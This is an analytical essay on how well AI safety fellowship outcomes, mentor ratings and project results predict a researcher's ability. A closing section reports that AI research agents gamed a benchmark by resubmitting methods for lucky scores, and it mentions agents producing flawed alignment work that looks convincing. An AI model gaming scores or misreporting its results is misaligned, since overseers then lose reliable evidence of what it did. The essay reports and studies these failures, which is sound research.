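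The weak correlation between mentor ratings and plan grades may be due more to the plans than to the mentors. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected their plans because they already had funding or did not want an extension, and some mentors told fellows to put their research first. Plan grades are also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published, with correlations between -0.04 and +0.08. MATS concludes that mentor ratings are the cleaner measure. They may be, but a weak correlation between two measures can't show which one is less accurate. It is slight evidence for the halo effect, since a fellow's broad ability should also show in her plan.

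### How first judgments hold up

A reference is a prediction, so the test of a mentor's judgment is how the fellow does later. The alignment field has one small record of this kind, which an anonymous senior researcher sent to LawrenceC (2023) for *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. This researcher listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed now. Among 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety, the average change was 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

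So the first impressions were about right on average, but the spread matters much more when judging one person. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the 60 moved by more than a point and about one in seven by more than two. Most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8, and two points is two-thirds of that range. Someone who started at 6.5 had about a two in three chance of ending up between 5.1 and 7.9, anywhere from near the bottom of the group to near the top.

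How much the first ratings predicted depends on how widely the ratings varied between people, and the researcher doesn't give that figure. If both sets had the same standard deviation *s* and correlated at *r*, then

$$1.37 = s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

If *s* were 1.5, the correlation would be 0.58, which would make a first meeting surprisingly informative. The correlation would be 0.35 if *s* were 1.2, and close to zero if *s* were 1.

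The two people with the highest current ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those with the best first impressions mostly stayed where they were or slipped a little, while those with poor ones varied more and tended to rise. This is regression to the mean, since an extreme first rating usually reflects some luck that is unlikely to recur. The researcher did not think even the people who kept their high ratings were likely to be top-tier. The researcher thought they would more likely than not get a job at a safety organization, but had doubts even about that on rereading.

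These figures don't transfer directly to mentors. The first ratings came from a single meeting, and the researcher reconstructed them years later. Knowing how people had turned out probably pulled the remembered ratings toward the current ones, so the ratings may have changed more than the figures show. Some ratings also changed because the people themselves improved or lost interest.

A mentor with twelve weekly meetings should do better than someone with one, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose that a judgment from one meeting has an error of 1.4 points. If the errors were independent from week to week, averaging twelve meetings would reduce the error to about 0.4. But some errors are the same every week, because the project suits the fellow unusually well or the mentor happens to like how she explains things. If half of the error variance is of this kind, twelve meetings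 reduce the error only to

$$\sqrt{0.98 + \frac{0.98}{12}} \approx 1.0 \text{ point.}$$

More meetings would hardly help after that. A different project or a different mentor would.

Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told LawrenceC that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She usually wanted to know how fast candidates were growing, which is harder to assess than what they can already do. Their performance also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much energy she had put into managing them. She thought some of the people she turned down had much better technical skills than she did at their age. Barnes had also misjudged her own fit for technical research. She spent most of an early research internship stuck on what she thought was an algorithmic problem but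 was actually a bug she had introduced, and she concluded that she was not a good fit.

### Work samples in other fields

Personnel psychologists have studied the same problem with far more data. Their nearest equivalent to a fellowship is the work sample test, in which a candidate does part of the job and the employer scores the result. A test's validity is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance at work. In a widely cited summary from 1998, work samples had the highest validity, at 0.54. Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the old and new figures.

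| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Value exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 |

Some estimates fell because of newer data, and others because researchers changed a statistical correction. Employers hire only some applicants, so studies of employees cover a narrower range of people, which makes a test look weaker than it is. Earlier researchers calculated the correction for this from studies of applicants. They then applied it to studies of current employees, about 80 percent of the total, where it was usually much too large. Some psychologists object that leaving the correction out makes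 the estimates too low.

A test with a validity of 0.33 is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it gives weak evidence about one person. If two random candidates take a work sample test, the one with the higher score will be the better worker about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A fellowship could do better or worse than that. It lasts hundreds of hours, while a work sample test usually takes a few, so a bad day matters much less. But every candidate in a work sample test does the same task and the employer scores them all the same way, whereas fellows have different projects, mentors and amounts of help. Sackett and colleagues also note that work samples generally don't suit entry-level hiring when people learn the skills after they start, and many fellows are still learning the tools in their first weeks.

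### A more useful reference

Judging by the interview figures, standard testimonials seem worth trying. A structured interview, in which the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers in a fixed way, has more than twice the validity of an unstructured one. A fixed form could similarly make testimonials more valid. But it would standardize only the questions, and the fellows would still have done different work under different conditions.

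Asking mentors for events as well as scores should help with the halo effect. An employer learns more about independence from "Gave up on the first approach in week four, before I suggested it" than from a score of 8, and a mentor would find it harder to write that about every fellow. The form could also include questions about how much help the fellow had and how her work in the last month compared with the first. The comparison would be relevant to Barnes's worry about growth.

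Mentors would still have a reason to be kind, because they know that a lukewarm reference can keep a fellow from getting a job. In an alumni survey that MATS analyzed, 21 people named a reference from their mentor as one of the ways the program had helped them, compared with 32 who named improved skills. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond.

Even with a form, somebody has to calibrate each mentor's evaluations by keeping the past ones and comparing them with how the fellows turned out. An employer who has hired three of a mentor's fellows can do this from memory, but an employer reading that mentor's first reference has nothing to compare it with.

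## How much of the result is due to the mentor?

A calibrated reference still describes how a fellow did in one placement, under one mentor. Suppose the engineer's mentor reads her updates every day, while an equally able fellow in another stream has a mentor who is rushing to finish a paper. The engineer will probably produce better work. Even if both mentors described what they saw accurately, an employer comparing the references would wrongly conclude that she was the better researcher.

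A simple model separates the things that go into a result:

$$\text{result} = \text{average} + \text{person} + \text{mentor} + \text{match} + \text{project} + \text{chance}$$

The person term is what the engineer would bring to any placement. The mentor term is what her mentor adds for every fellow, whether through good advice or generous marking, and it can be negative. The match term is how well she and this mentor suit each other, beyond what each brings to any pairing. The project also matters, because some projects go better than others whoever works on them. Chance covers everything else, such as a week of illness or a rival team publishing first.

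One placement gives a fellow a single result that depends on five unknowns. She may finish with a rating, a paper and her own notes, but these all come from the same mentor and project, so she can't use them to tell how much each unknown contributed. The four scores in a MATS evaluation don't solve this, because they mostly reflect one overall opinion.

No published study appears to have measured the mentor's share of the result in alignment fellowships. The closest is MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which tries to predict mentors' ratings in three cohorts from application information such as coding test scores and education. For the last two cohorts, it also uses reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. The predictors explain 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings. The analysis attributes much of the rest to what happens after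 the application, such as the project and how well the mentor fits, but it measures neither of these.

The unexplained part also includes lasting differences between people that an application doesn't reveal, such as how they react to a failed experiment. The explained part is probably overestimated, because the samples are small. The last cohort has 55 fellows and apparently nine predictors, and nine columns of random numbers would explain about 17 percent of the variation on average. So applications predict ratings poorly, but we can't conclude that mentors account for the rest of the variation.

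### Discounting an impressive result

Suppose, for illustration, that lasting differences between people account for 40 percent of the variation in results, and that mentor, match, project and chance account for 15 percent each. One placement then has a reliability of 0.40. This may be too high, because the guess of 0.48 was for two mentors rating the same work, and a second placement would change the project and the supervision as well as the judge.

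Say the engineer finishes 1.5 standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 93 percent of fellows. The best guess for her next placement, with a new mentor and project, is

$$0.40 \times 1.5 = 0.6$$

standard deviations above the average, which would put her ahead of about 73 percent. She would also have about a one in four chance of doing worse than the average fellow. She has good reason to be pleased, but less than the first result suggests.

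A second placement with a different mentor and project would help a good deal. If one placement has reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* placements:

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With *r* at 0.40, two placements have a reliability of 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.57.

| Placements with different mentors and projects | Reliability | Best guess for the next result, if results so far average +1.5 |
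|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 | +0.86 |
| 3 | 0.67 | +1.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 | +1.20 |

Few people will do six fellowships, and anyone who did would have changed as a researcher by the end. The formula ignores this learning, so it suits two placements close together better than two that are years apart. It also assumes that the placements are independent. If the engineer picks a second mentor who works just like the first, she will learn less about her fit than the table suggests.

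More time with the same mentor, like more meetings, helps much less. According to MATS (2026), about 75 percent of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. If a fellow keeps her mentor and project, only chance averages out, so with the shares above, the reliability of her result could never exceed 40 / 85, or 0.47. Another twelve weeks elsewhere would raise it to 0.57. In practice, the extension should do somewhat better than 0.47 because the mentor contributes less to the result during that time.

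### How mentors differ

MATS calls its mentorship "intentionally varied". Mentors differ in how directive they are, how often they meet their fellows and whether they concentrate on the overall question or the technical details. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, fellows reported a median of two hours a week with a mentor and a mean of three, so a minority got much more than two. One fellow told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor read updates daily, sent ideas several times a week and helped to write the paper. Another had a remote mentor. In the final weeks they met once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, and the fellow spent most of that time reporting progress.

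How far away a mentor lives is only a rough guide to how much attention their fellows get. In summer 2023, some mentors who lived in the Bay Area almost never came to the MATS office, while one team with a mentor on another continent got more time with their mentor than at least a quarter of fellows did. But a remote mentor can't drop by and notice that a fellow is stuck.

Mentors also want different things from a fellow. Some need an engineer to run their experiments, and others want something like a research assistant to help develop their agenda, or a researcher who will find her own questions. In summer 2023, some fellows wavered at the start because they expected direction from mentors who wanted them to find their own. Others were given a ready-made project when they would have liked more freedom. Junior mentors seemed more likely to want collaborators to help develop their research,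 while senior mentors with established agendas tended to want people who could either carry out experiments or work out for themselves what to do.

The engineer's result could therefore depend heavily on what kind of mentor she got. She has learned from four years in software to turn a clear request into working code, so she would probably do well in a stream that needs experiments run. But one MATS mentor recently looked for fellows who would be happy to think for the whole program without feeling much pressure to produce anything. She might find that wonderful or hopeless, and her result in a stream that runs experiments would be poor evidence either way.

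There is some evidence that streams look for different people. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave applicants a central score before each stream ranked its own applicants. *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of only about 0.20 between the central score and a stream's ranking, with some streams above 0.5 and others negative. MATS also found that interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills such as communication.

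This makes it plausible that the match term is large, but it is evidence about whom mentors want, not how fellows do once they arrive. Some streams may also rank people idiosyncratically, in which case a low correlation reflects noise. MATS would need to check whether fellows whose strengths suited their stream did better than equally strong fellows in other streams.

### Time, experience and generous marking

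In its 2024 survey of former fellows, MATS found that 72 percent of respondents considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. It also found that less valuable mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. The most valuable mentors had more of both and included several safety researchers at leading AI companies.

These are opinions from 72 people, just under half of those MATS could have heard from. A fellow whose project failed may remember her mentor less kindly. More importantly, the best mentors may also get the strongest fellows. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter 2023-24 cohort, some mentors accepted a third of their applicants and others fewer than 3 percent. If a mentor takes one applicant in forty, the fellows will probably do well even if the mentor contributes little. When a program lets mentors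 and applicants rank each other, good matches create this problem.

Still, the engineer can use what she knows about her mentor to interpret her result. On the illustrative figures, a typical difference between mentors shifts a result by about 0.4 standard deviations. If she finishes 1.5 above average with a mentor who was that much more helpful than usual, subtracting the 0.4 and discounting the remaining 1.1 puts the best guess for her next placement at about 0.5. If her mentor was that much less helpful than usual, the same calculation gives about 0.9. A good result is therefore much more impressive under an absent mentor, provided the mentor was not also a lenient marker.

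Generous marking is a problem in other fields too. Rockoff and Speroni (2011) compared evaluations of newly hired teachers, some of them made by mentors, with how much the teachers' pupils learned. They found that some evaluators were much more lenient than others. Differences between ratings given by the same mentor predicted teachers' effectiveness much better than differences between ratings given by different mentors.

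An employer might therefore want to compare the engineer only with other fellows in her stream. But the median fellow in the winter 2024-25 cohort shared a mentor with just two others, and their ratings contain luck of their own. If mentors account for a share *M* of the variation, and the employer subtracts the average rating of *n* other fellows in the stream, the reliability of the difference is

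$$\frac{0.40}{(1 - M)(1 + 1/n)}$$

With *M* at 0.15 and *n* at 2, this comes to 0.31, which is worse than the 0.40 for the unadjusted rating. The employer would need ratings for at least six other fellows for the comparison to help. A mentor who has supervised several cohorts could provide them, but a new mentor couldn't. A comparison with two fellows would help only if differences between mentors made up more than a third of the variation, which may well be the case if some mentors give a 7 where others would give a 9.

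### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but 27 percent of those who applied for the winter 2026 cohort. Mentors now compete for places because MATS can't fund all the fellows they want. For winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to admit 80.

To choose among people who applied to be mentors, MATS recruited 12 advisers from AI companies' safety teams, nonprofits, policy organizations and funders. The advisers mostly rated applicants in their own fields, and the median applicant got ratings from four advisers. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7, mainly to cover a wider range of research. The mentors then chose the fellows, who often chose their own projects.

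This selection should make mentors more alike, and so make fellows' results easier to compare. The size of this effect depends on how well the advisers can assess prospective mentors. They can judge well whether a research agenda is promising, and the application form asks about mentoring experience, but they will seldom have seen a prospective mentor supervise anyone. MATS knows more about returning mentors, and uses ratings from their former fellows and research managers when deciding how many fellows to give them. It has no such ratings for new mentors, who made up 16 of the 23 mentors in winter 2023-24.

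Trying to cover many kinds of research also makes it harder to give fellows similar supervision. It makes sense for MATS to accept a mentor with an unusual agenda and moderate ratings, because the agenda might prove important. But a fellow who works on it will have a different experience from one in a large, established stream, and nobody will know how to adjust for that when comparing them.

The mix of mentors has also changed. A growing number care more about whether a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, than about whether she has thought about AI safety strategy. The engineer would probably get a higher rating from the mentors of 2026 than from those of 2022 for the same work.

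### Can research managers make up for weak supervision?

Research managers could reduce the differences between mentors by giving every fellow some reliable help. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 92 percent of the fellows surveyed met a research manager at least once. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows how much this helped. The median estimates were 10 percent more work done and 10 productive hours gained over the ten weeks, and the averages were 14 percent and 21 hours.

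If everyone had gained 10 percent, though, the gaps between fellows would have been as wide as before. Research managers narrow these gaps only if they give the most help to the fellows whose mentors give the least. This happened in at least one case, where a fellow whose mentor knew the project only at a high level got enough guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations with others in the program. The averages also show that a few people gained much more than the rest, but Rocket and colleagues do not report whether these people had the busiest mentors.

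Their reports can also help a mentor who is willing but short of time. One such mentor learned from them about small problems and dissatisfaction that would otherwise probably have come to light much later or not at all.

A research manager usually can't tell a fellow that her experiment has a subtle flaw or that someone tried the idea two years ago. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40 percent suggested that the manager could use more research experience. Managers also differ. One mentor thought they had "quite different working styles" and wanted to try another to see who suited them best. So research managers may reduce the differences between mentors but add smaller differences of their own.

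### Students who lost their professors

Strong students look for strong supervisors, so comparing the students of good and bad supervisors is not enough to show how much supervisors matter. In Germany in the 1920s, outstanding mathematics students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to work with the leading professors. Between 1923 and 1938, about 30 percent of doctoral students in the ten best departments published their dissertation in a top journal, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. That gap could reflect the teaching, the students or both.

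In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) separated the effect of professors from the talent of their doctoral students. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors from the universities, including about 18 percent of all mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost nobody. The dismissals were unrelated to the doctoral students' talent. Waldinger rated each department by how often other researchers had cited its professors' work, and compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors and departments that didn't. The data cover 690 students and decades of their careers.

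An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, from an average of 24 percent. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, from an average of 19 percent, and the chance of ever being cited by 16 points, from an average of 30 percent.

We can turn these effects into rough shares of the variation, to set beside the 15 percent assumed for mentors. For an outcome that happens to a fraction *p* of students, the share is the squared effect divided by *p*(1 − *p*). For publication, that gives

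$$\frac{0.13^2}{0.24 \times 0.76} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 percent, with about 7 percent for becoming a full professor and 12 percent for ever being cited. The assumed 15 percent is therefore not absurd, but the comparison is loose. Waldinger measured the average quality of a whole department, and professors in the same department could be very different supervisors. The effect could also have come from lectures, contacts or the department's reputation. Students' own supervisors do seem to have mattered, though. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), highly cited professors had supervised the students whose careers suffered most.

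The results only partly apply to fellowships. Doctoral students worked on their dissertations for about three years, while a fellowship lasts twelve weeks, so a mentor probably has much less effect on a fellow's later career than a professor has on a student's. But a mentor could have more effect on the result of the fellowship itself, because a fellow who gets bad advice in week two has little time to recover, while a PhD student can waste three months and still write a good thesis.

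Supervisors who get the best immediate results also don't always do students the most good. Waldinger cites research by Carrell and West, which found that undergraduates taught mathematics and science by more senior and experienced teachers did worse in those teachers' courses but better in the courses that followed. Similarly, the engineer may write a better paper in twelve weeks if her mentor gives her a clear plan every Monday, but she may gain more skill, and get a worse rating, if the mentor lets her struggle.

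### Trying several supervisors

Many American PhD programs in biology have students spend several weeks in each of a few laboratories before choosing a supervisor. These rotations are mainly for finding a good match, but they also let several supervisors work with the same student, which a single fellowship can't do. If one supervisor thinks a student is weak and two others think she is excellent, the problem is probably in the first laboratory.

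A fellowship could copy this by splitting its twelve weeks between two mentors. Suppose chance matters twice as much in a six-week placement as in a twelve-week one and everything else stays the same. Each half would have a reliability of about 0.35, and the two together would have 0.52, compared with 0.40 for one long placement. But this calculation ignores the time it takes to get started. Kane's team at MATS spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas, and a fellow who did that twice would have only about two weeks left for research. Two short placements would therefore mainly test how well she starts projects and give very little evidence of how she finishes them.

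Some mentors return for several cohorts, and some people do SPAR or AI Safety Camp before MATS. Without changing their format, programs could link their records to see how closely a person's results agree under different mentors, and how much one mentor's fellows resemble each other. Sorting would still be a problem, because strong fellows would tend to find strong mentors each time, but the estimates would be better than made-up numbers.

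### When the mentor is part of the prospect

A mentor makes the result of a fellowship harder to interpret, but a good one is also of lasting value to the fellow, because a research career depends heavily on the people someone works with. Among the former fellows MATS surveyed in 2024, 54 percent had gained a mentor or adviser through the program. One described almost two years of "continuous productive research dialogue" with theirs.

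The engineer's next job determines how much of the mentor's contribution she should count. If she joins her mentor's organization and they keep working together, she keeps the benefit of both the mentor and the match. On the illustrative shares, 70 percent of what made her result differ from the average would then carry over, so she should discount that difference by 30 percent. If she takes a job elsewhere, only the 40 percent that belongs to her carries over, so she should discount the difference by 60 percent.

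She may also deserve some credit for the match. Suppose she wrote to several former fellows before ranking the streams, learned that one famous mentor rarely replied to messages, and chose a less famous one who replied more often. She could do the same when she looks for her next supervisor, so part of the mentor term should be credited to her. But MATS also deserves much of the credit, because it screened the mentors and gathered them in one place. Outside the program she would have to find mentors herself, and short-staffed employers may have nobody free to supervise her closely.

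A fellow can learn which kind of supervision to look for even if she works with her mentor for only twelve weeks. If she did well with a mentor who set clear tasks, she has a reason to prefer a team that works that way.

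## How does the project set for a fellow change what is tested?

Clear tasks help some fellows do well, but they also limit what a fellowship can reveal. Suppose the engineer joins a 2026 AI Safety Camp project on probes, simple classifiers that monitor an AI model for worrying behavior. The project lead has already chosen the question of when probes fail and how to make them more robust. The project needs little background knowledge, so she could run an experiment in the first week or two and would probably have something to show after three months. But she wouldn't learn whether she could have found the question herself. She would learn more about that if a mentor just told her to find a good question about monitoring AI models, but she might spend the whole three months on ideas that didn't work.

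Scoping a project means deciding what question it addresses, how large it is and what would count as finishing it. When the mentor does the scoping, the project mainly tests execution and usually yields a result. Leaving it to the fellow tests research taste, but after three months the fellow often has nothing an outsider could judge.

This division isn't exact, because taste has two parts. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, choosing how to approach it. On the probes project, the engineer would still have to decide which attack to try first and when to give up on it, so the project would test her tactical taste unless the lead planned every experiment for her.

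### Who does the scoping

SPAR asks mentors to propose projects that fit into three months of part-time work and to explain how the work would reduce catastrophic risk. The mentor has therefore decided what to ask and why it matters before a fellow applies. A SPAR project can show whether she can carry out this kind of work and whether she enjoys it. Nobody grades her main strategic decision, which is choosing the projects to apply for.

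AI Safety Camp gives the two tests to different people. Team members get roughly the same test as SPAR fellows, while the project lead has to propose and defend a question. For the 2026 edition, it promised at least one call to everyone who applied on time to lead a project, and judged the proposals only after applicants had responded to feedback. The idea didn't have to be original, as long as the lead understood it and why it was worth doing. Leading a project is therefore a fair test of whether someone can develop a question with help, but a weaker test of whether she can find one. The engineer couldn't take this test yet, because leads of research projects need some research experience.

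At MATS, mentors and fellows usually scope projects together. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, Rocket and colleagues found that mentors most commonly "shaped" their fellows' projects, while some assigned topics or offered a list. According to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the plan fellows write during the program should be about two to five pages long and take five to eight hours. Fellows had to justify their choice of project and describe the main ways it could fail. The grading rubric also covered how the timeline would change if the planned work didn't succeed.

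These are good questions about taste, but the answers don't reflect only the fellow's judgment. She consulted her mentor in choosing the project, could get comments from research managers and other fellows, and could submit a joint plan with her team. A good plan shows that she can explain and defend a choice, which is easier than making it alone.

For the cohort that began in September 2026, MATS expected fellows to choose a research direction with their mentors and then develop an independent one as the program went on. This order is sensible because a fellow barely knows the area when she chooses her first direction, so her second is better evidence of her taste. But the main program lasted only ten weeks, which left little time to find out whether the second direction was any good.

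The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives fellows more say in choosing their project. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose their own topic with advice from a supervisor. They can produce a white paper or an op-ed, so finishing doesn't depend on an experiment working.

A fellow can also misunderstand what a project tests. One fellow in the winter 2023-24 cohort had two mentors. The first wanted someone to write code without thinking about the larger question, but the fellow realized this too late. The second left the direction open, and the fellow felt mostly alone with it. The same fellow could have seemed too inquisitive to the first mentor and too dependent to the second.

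### Success and failure on easy and hard projects

What we can infer about a fellow from a result depends on how likely that result was regardless of her ability. As an invented example, suppose the engineer has a 30 percent chance of being a strong researcher in her direction. On an easy project, strong researchers succeed 95 percent of the time and everyone else 75 percent. On a hard project, strong researchers succeed 30 percent of the time and everyone else 10 percent.

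| Outcome | How often it happens on that project | Chance afterwards that she is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy project | 81% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy project | 19% | 8% |
| Success on a hard project | 16% | 56% |
| Failure on a hard project | 84% | 25% |

The likely outcome of an easy or a hard project barely changes the estimate of a fellow's fit. Success on the easy project shows that she can use the tools and finish something, which most fellows can do. If she fails on the hard one, that is little evidence against her, because even strong researchers usually fail at such projects.

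Unlikely outcomes are much more informative about fit than likely ones. Failure on an easy project is evidence of poor fit, provided the project really was easy. Mentors can misjudge this, because a task that takes an expert two days may take a newcomer a month. Beth Barnes, for example, lost most of an internship to a bug. Success on a hard project is the strongest evidence of good fit, but an employer should still ask who had the idea that made it work.

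On these figures, the easy and hard projects are equally informative on average. If *p* is the initial chance that she is strong, and strong researchers and others succeed at rates *s* and *o*, the result will move the estimate by an average of

$$2p(1-p)(s-o)$$

Success rates for strong researchers and others differ by 20 points in both cases, so the result moves the estimate by 8.4 points on average. A moderately difficult project, where strong researchers succeed 70 percent of the time and others 35 percent, would move it by an average of 14.7 points. Mentors who want to learn about their fellows should therefore avoid projects that nearly everyone or nearly nobody finishes.

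### Why a null result says little

A hard project may fail because the fellow did it badly or because the idea was wrong. Suppose the engineer tests a risky idea that has a one in three chance of being true. If it is true, a strong researcher will find the effect 90 percent of the time and others 30 percent of the time. Overall, a strong researcher will then succeed 30 percent of the time and others 10 percent, the same rates as for the hard project in the table.

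Suppose a fellow tests an idea and finds nothing, and the chance that she is a strong researcher falls from 30 to 25 percent. At the end of the fellowship, nobody knows whether the idea was right. If another team later showed that it was, the chance would fall to 6 percent, because a strong researcher would probably have found the effect. If the idea turned out to be wrong, the chance would go back to 30 percent, because no amount of skill could have produced a positive result.

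How a fellow reached a null result is better evidence of fit than the result itself. She may have ruled the idea out in three weeks with careful controls and moved on, or spent eleven weeks on an experiment that could never have detected the effect. MATS lists willingness to revise or abandon initial ideas among the characteristics of fellows who thrive. A good decision to stop looks the same on a CV as giving up, so to judge her fairly, a mentor has to ask what she knew when she made each decision.

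### Who did what in a team?

When a team writes a paper together, as at LASR Labs, the paper is weaker evidence about each member. Suppose its quality is the average of *n* people's contributions, which vary equally and independently. The correlation between the paper's quality and one person's contribution is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a team of four, the correlation between the paper's quality and one member's contribution is 0.5, so the paper's quality accounts for only a quarter of the variation in what that member contributed, even before we allow for luck or the supervisor's influence.

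Division of labor adds to the problem. The engineer's teammates would probably ask her to write the code, because she is the best at it. The team might publish a very good paper without her ever choosing an experiment, and she would have tested only the skill she already knew she had.

A person working inside the team sees more than a reader of the paper. AI Safety Camp requires project leads to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp, more than the two hours a typical MATS mentor gives a fellow. A lead could record who suggested each experiment and who found the mistakes. But leads are often fairly new to research and may be worse at judging how good the suggestions were.

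Team projects are a good test of teamwork, which most research jobs require. LASR Labs expects its program to suit people who want to join technical safety teams within a year. For them, it matters whether they can disagree with teammates about an experiment and keep working with them.

### Why theory takes longer to test

A fellow who trains small models can get feedback in a day, while a theory fellow may get almost none before the program ends. AI Safety Camp 2026 included both kinds of work. Besides the probes project, it had a project to map the unspoken assumptions behind the claim that AI will cause human extinction and find a minimal set that would be enough to support it. Another project aimed to formalize several arguments about AI systems that might evade human control by proposing new architectures, and to plan how to test those arguments.

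In that last project, a fellow could complete everything asked of her before any test took place. She would have to rely mostly on other people's opinions of the arguments. The project's description likewise cites a growing list of experienced researchers who agree. Agreement is some evidence, but her readers may share a mistaken assumption.

Depending on the project, two fellowships of the same length can provide very different amounts of evidence about a fellow's ability. Suppose an empirical fellow gets two informative results a week, or 24 in twelve weeks, while a theory fellow finishes two serious attempts at a proof. If every result were an equally noisy and independent sign of ability, the error in the theory fellow's estimate would be √12, or about 3.5, times as large. She would need twelve fellowships, nearly three years of full-time work, to get 24 results. The real gap can still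 be large, but it is probably smaller than this, because successive experiments often fail for the same reason and one good proof can be strong evidence of ability.

In MATS's agent foundations stream, a fellow who settles on a topic by the second week has about ten weeks left to learn the mathematics, try something and find out whether it works. A fellow with no theorem in week twelve has learned little about her ability. She may have learned a lot about whether she enjoys the work, because she has spent weeks thinking without knowing whether she was getting anywhere. Applicants to one theoretical project at AI Safety Camp were given a quick test of interest: they were told that its proposal had an unusual style and that finding it engaging was a good sign.

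A fellow's result in one research direction is also weak evidence of how she would do in the other. Twenty-four careful experiments on probes would show that the engineer can work quickly and learn from data, but not whether she can notice a hidden assumption in a proof. If she failed at a proof, she would likewise learn little about how she would do with experiments.

### When AI agents do the work

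Boyd Kane left all his coding at MATS to Claude Code, and in 2026 AI agents did more of a research project than the coding. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents a task that would have made a reasonable fellowship project. The agents had to reduce one alignment failure, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), in a small language model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on several benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures studied, the highest-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

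Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

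In a second comparison, which matters more for fellowships, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. If the engineer's project were to reduce sycophancy on fixed benchmarks, she could have an excellent result in the first week, but it would be very weak evidence of her speed or even of the quality of her initial idea.

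Agents have also become good at deciding which experiment to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this separately from coding. A model or a human expert described each experiment, and the same AI agent implemented it for everyone, with a limit of 40 hours on one GPU. A participant's score was

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the best expert needed to reach a result}}{\text{computing the participant needed to reach it}}$$

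The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best of the human experts who tried each task (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37). All eight tasks had quick feedback and easily verified results, so they tested tactical taste where it is easiest to exercise. On projects like these, a well-chosen series of experiments no longer shows that the fellow chose them, because a model could have.

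A fellowship could use this method to compare fellows' tactical taste in about a week, if every fellow had the same coding agent, the same computing budget and no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. The scores would be much easier to compare than twelve weeks of work on different projects, but they would measure an ability that employers may increasingly get from an AI model.

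Open-ended questions still leave more for a person to do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the main research question of an unpublished paper. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats. Two trials are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, a fellow who noticed an agent abandoning a good idea for a bad reason would show judgment that the agent lacked.

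*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models from literature up to 2025, with what people published in 2026. The models chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that people went on to use. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. A polished research plan is therefore weaker evidence of taste than it was in 2024. A mentor would learn more by asking which result would make the fellow abandon the plan.

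### Checking an agent's results

The engineer also has to notice when an agent's result is wrong. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They also found that training against a single benchmark didn't produce a fix that generalized. A fellow who reported the highest score could therefore be reporting a lucky run or a fix that works only on that benchmark.

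Many alignment research tasks have no benchmark that would reveal a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce work on these tasks that looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People who can find such errors will be valuable, but a fellow can't easily tell whether she is one of them, because she doesn't know what she has missed.

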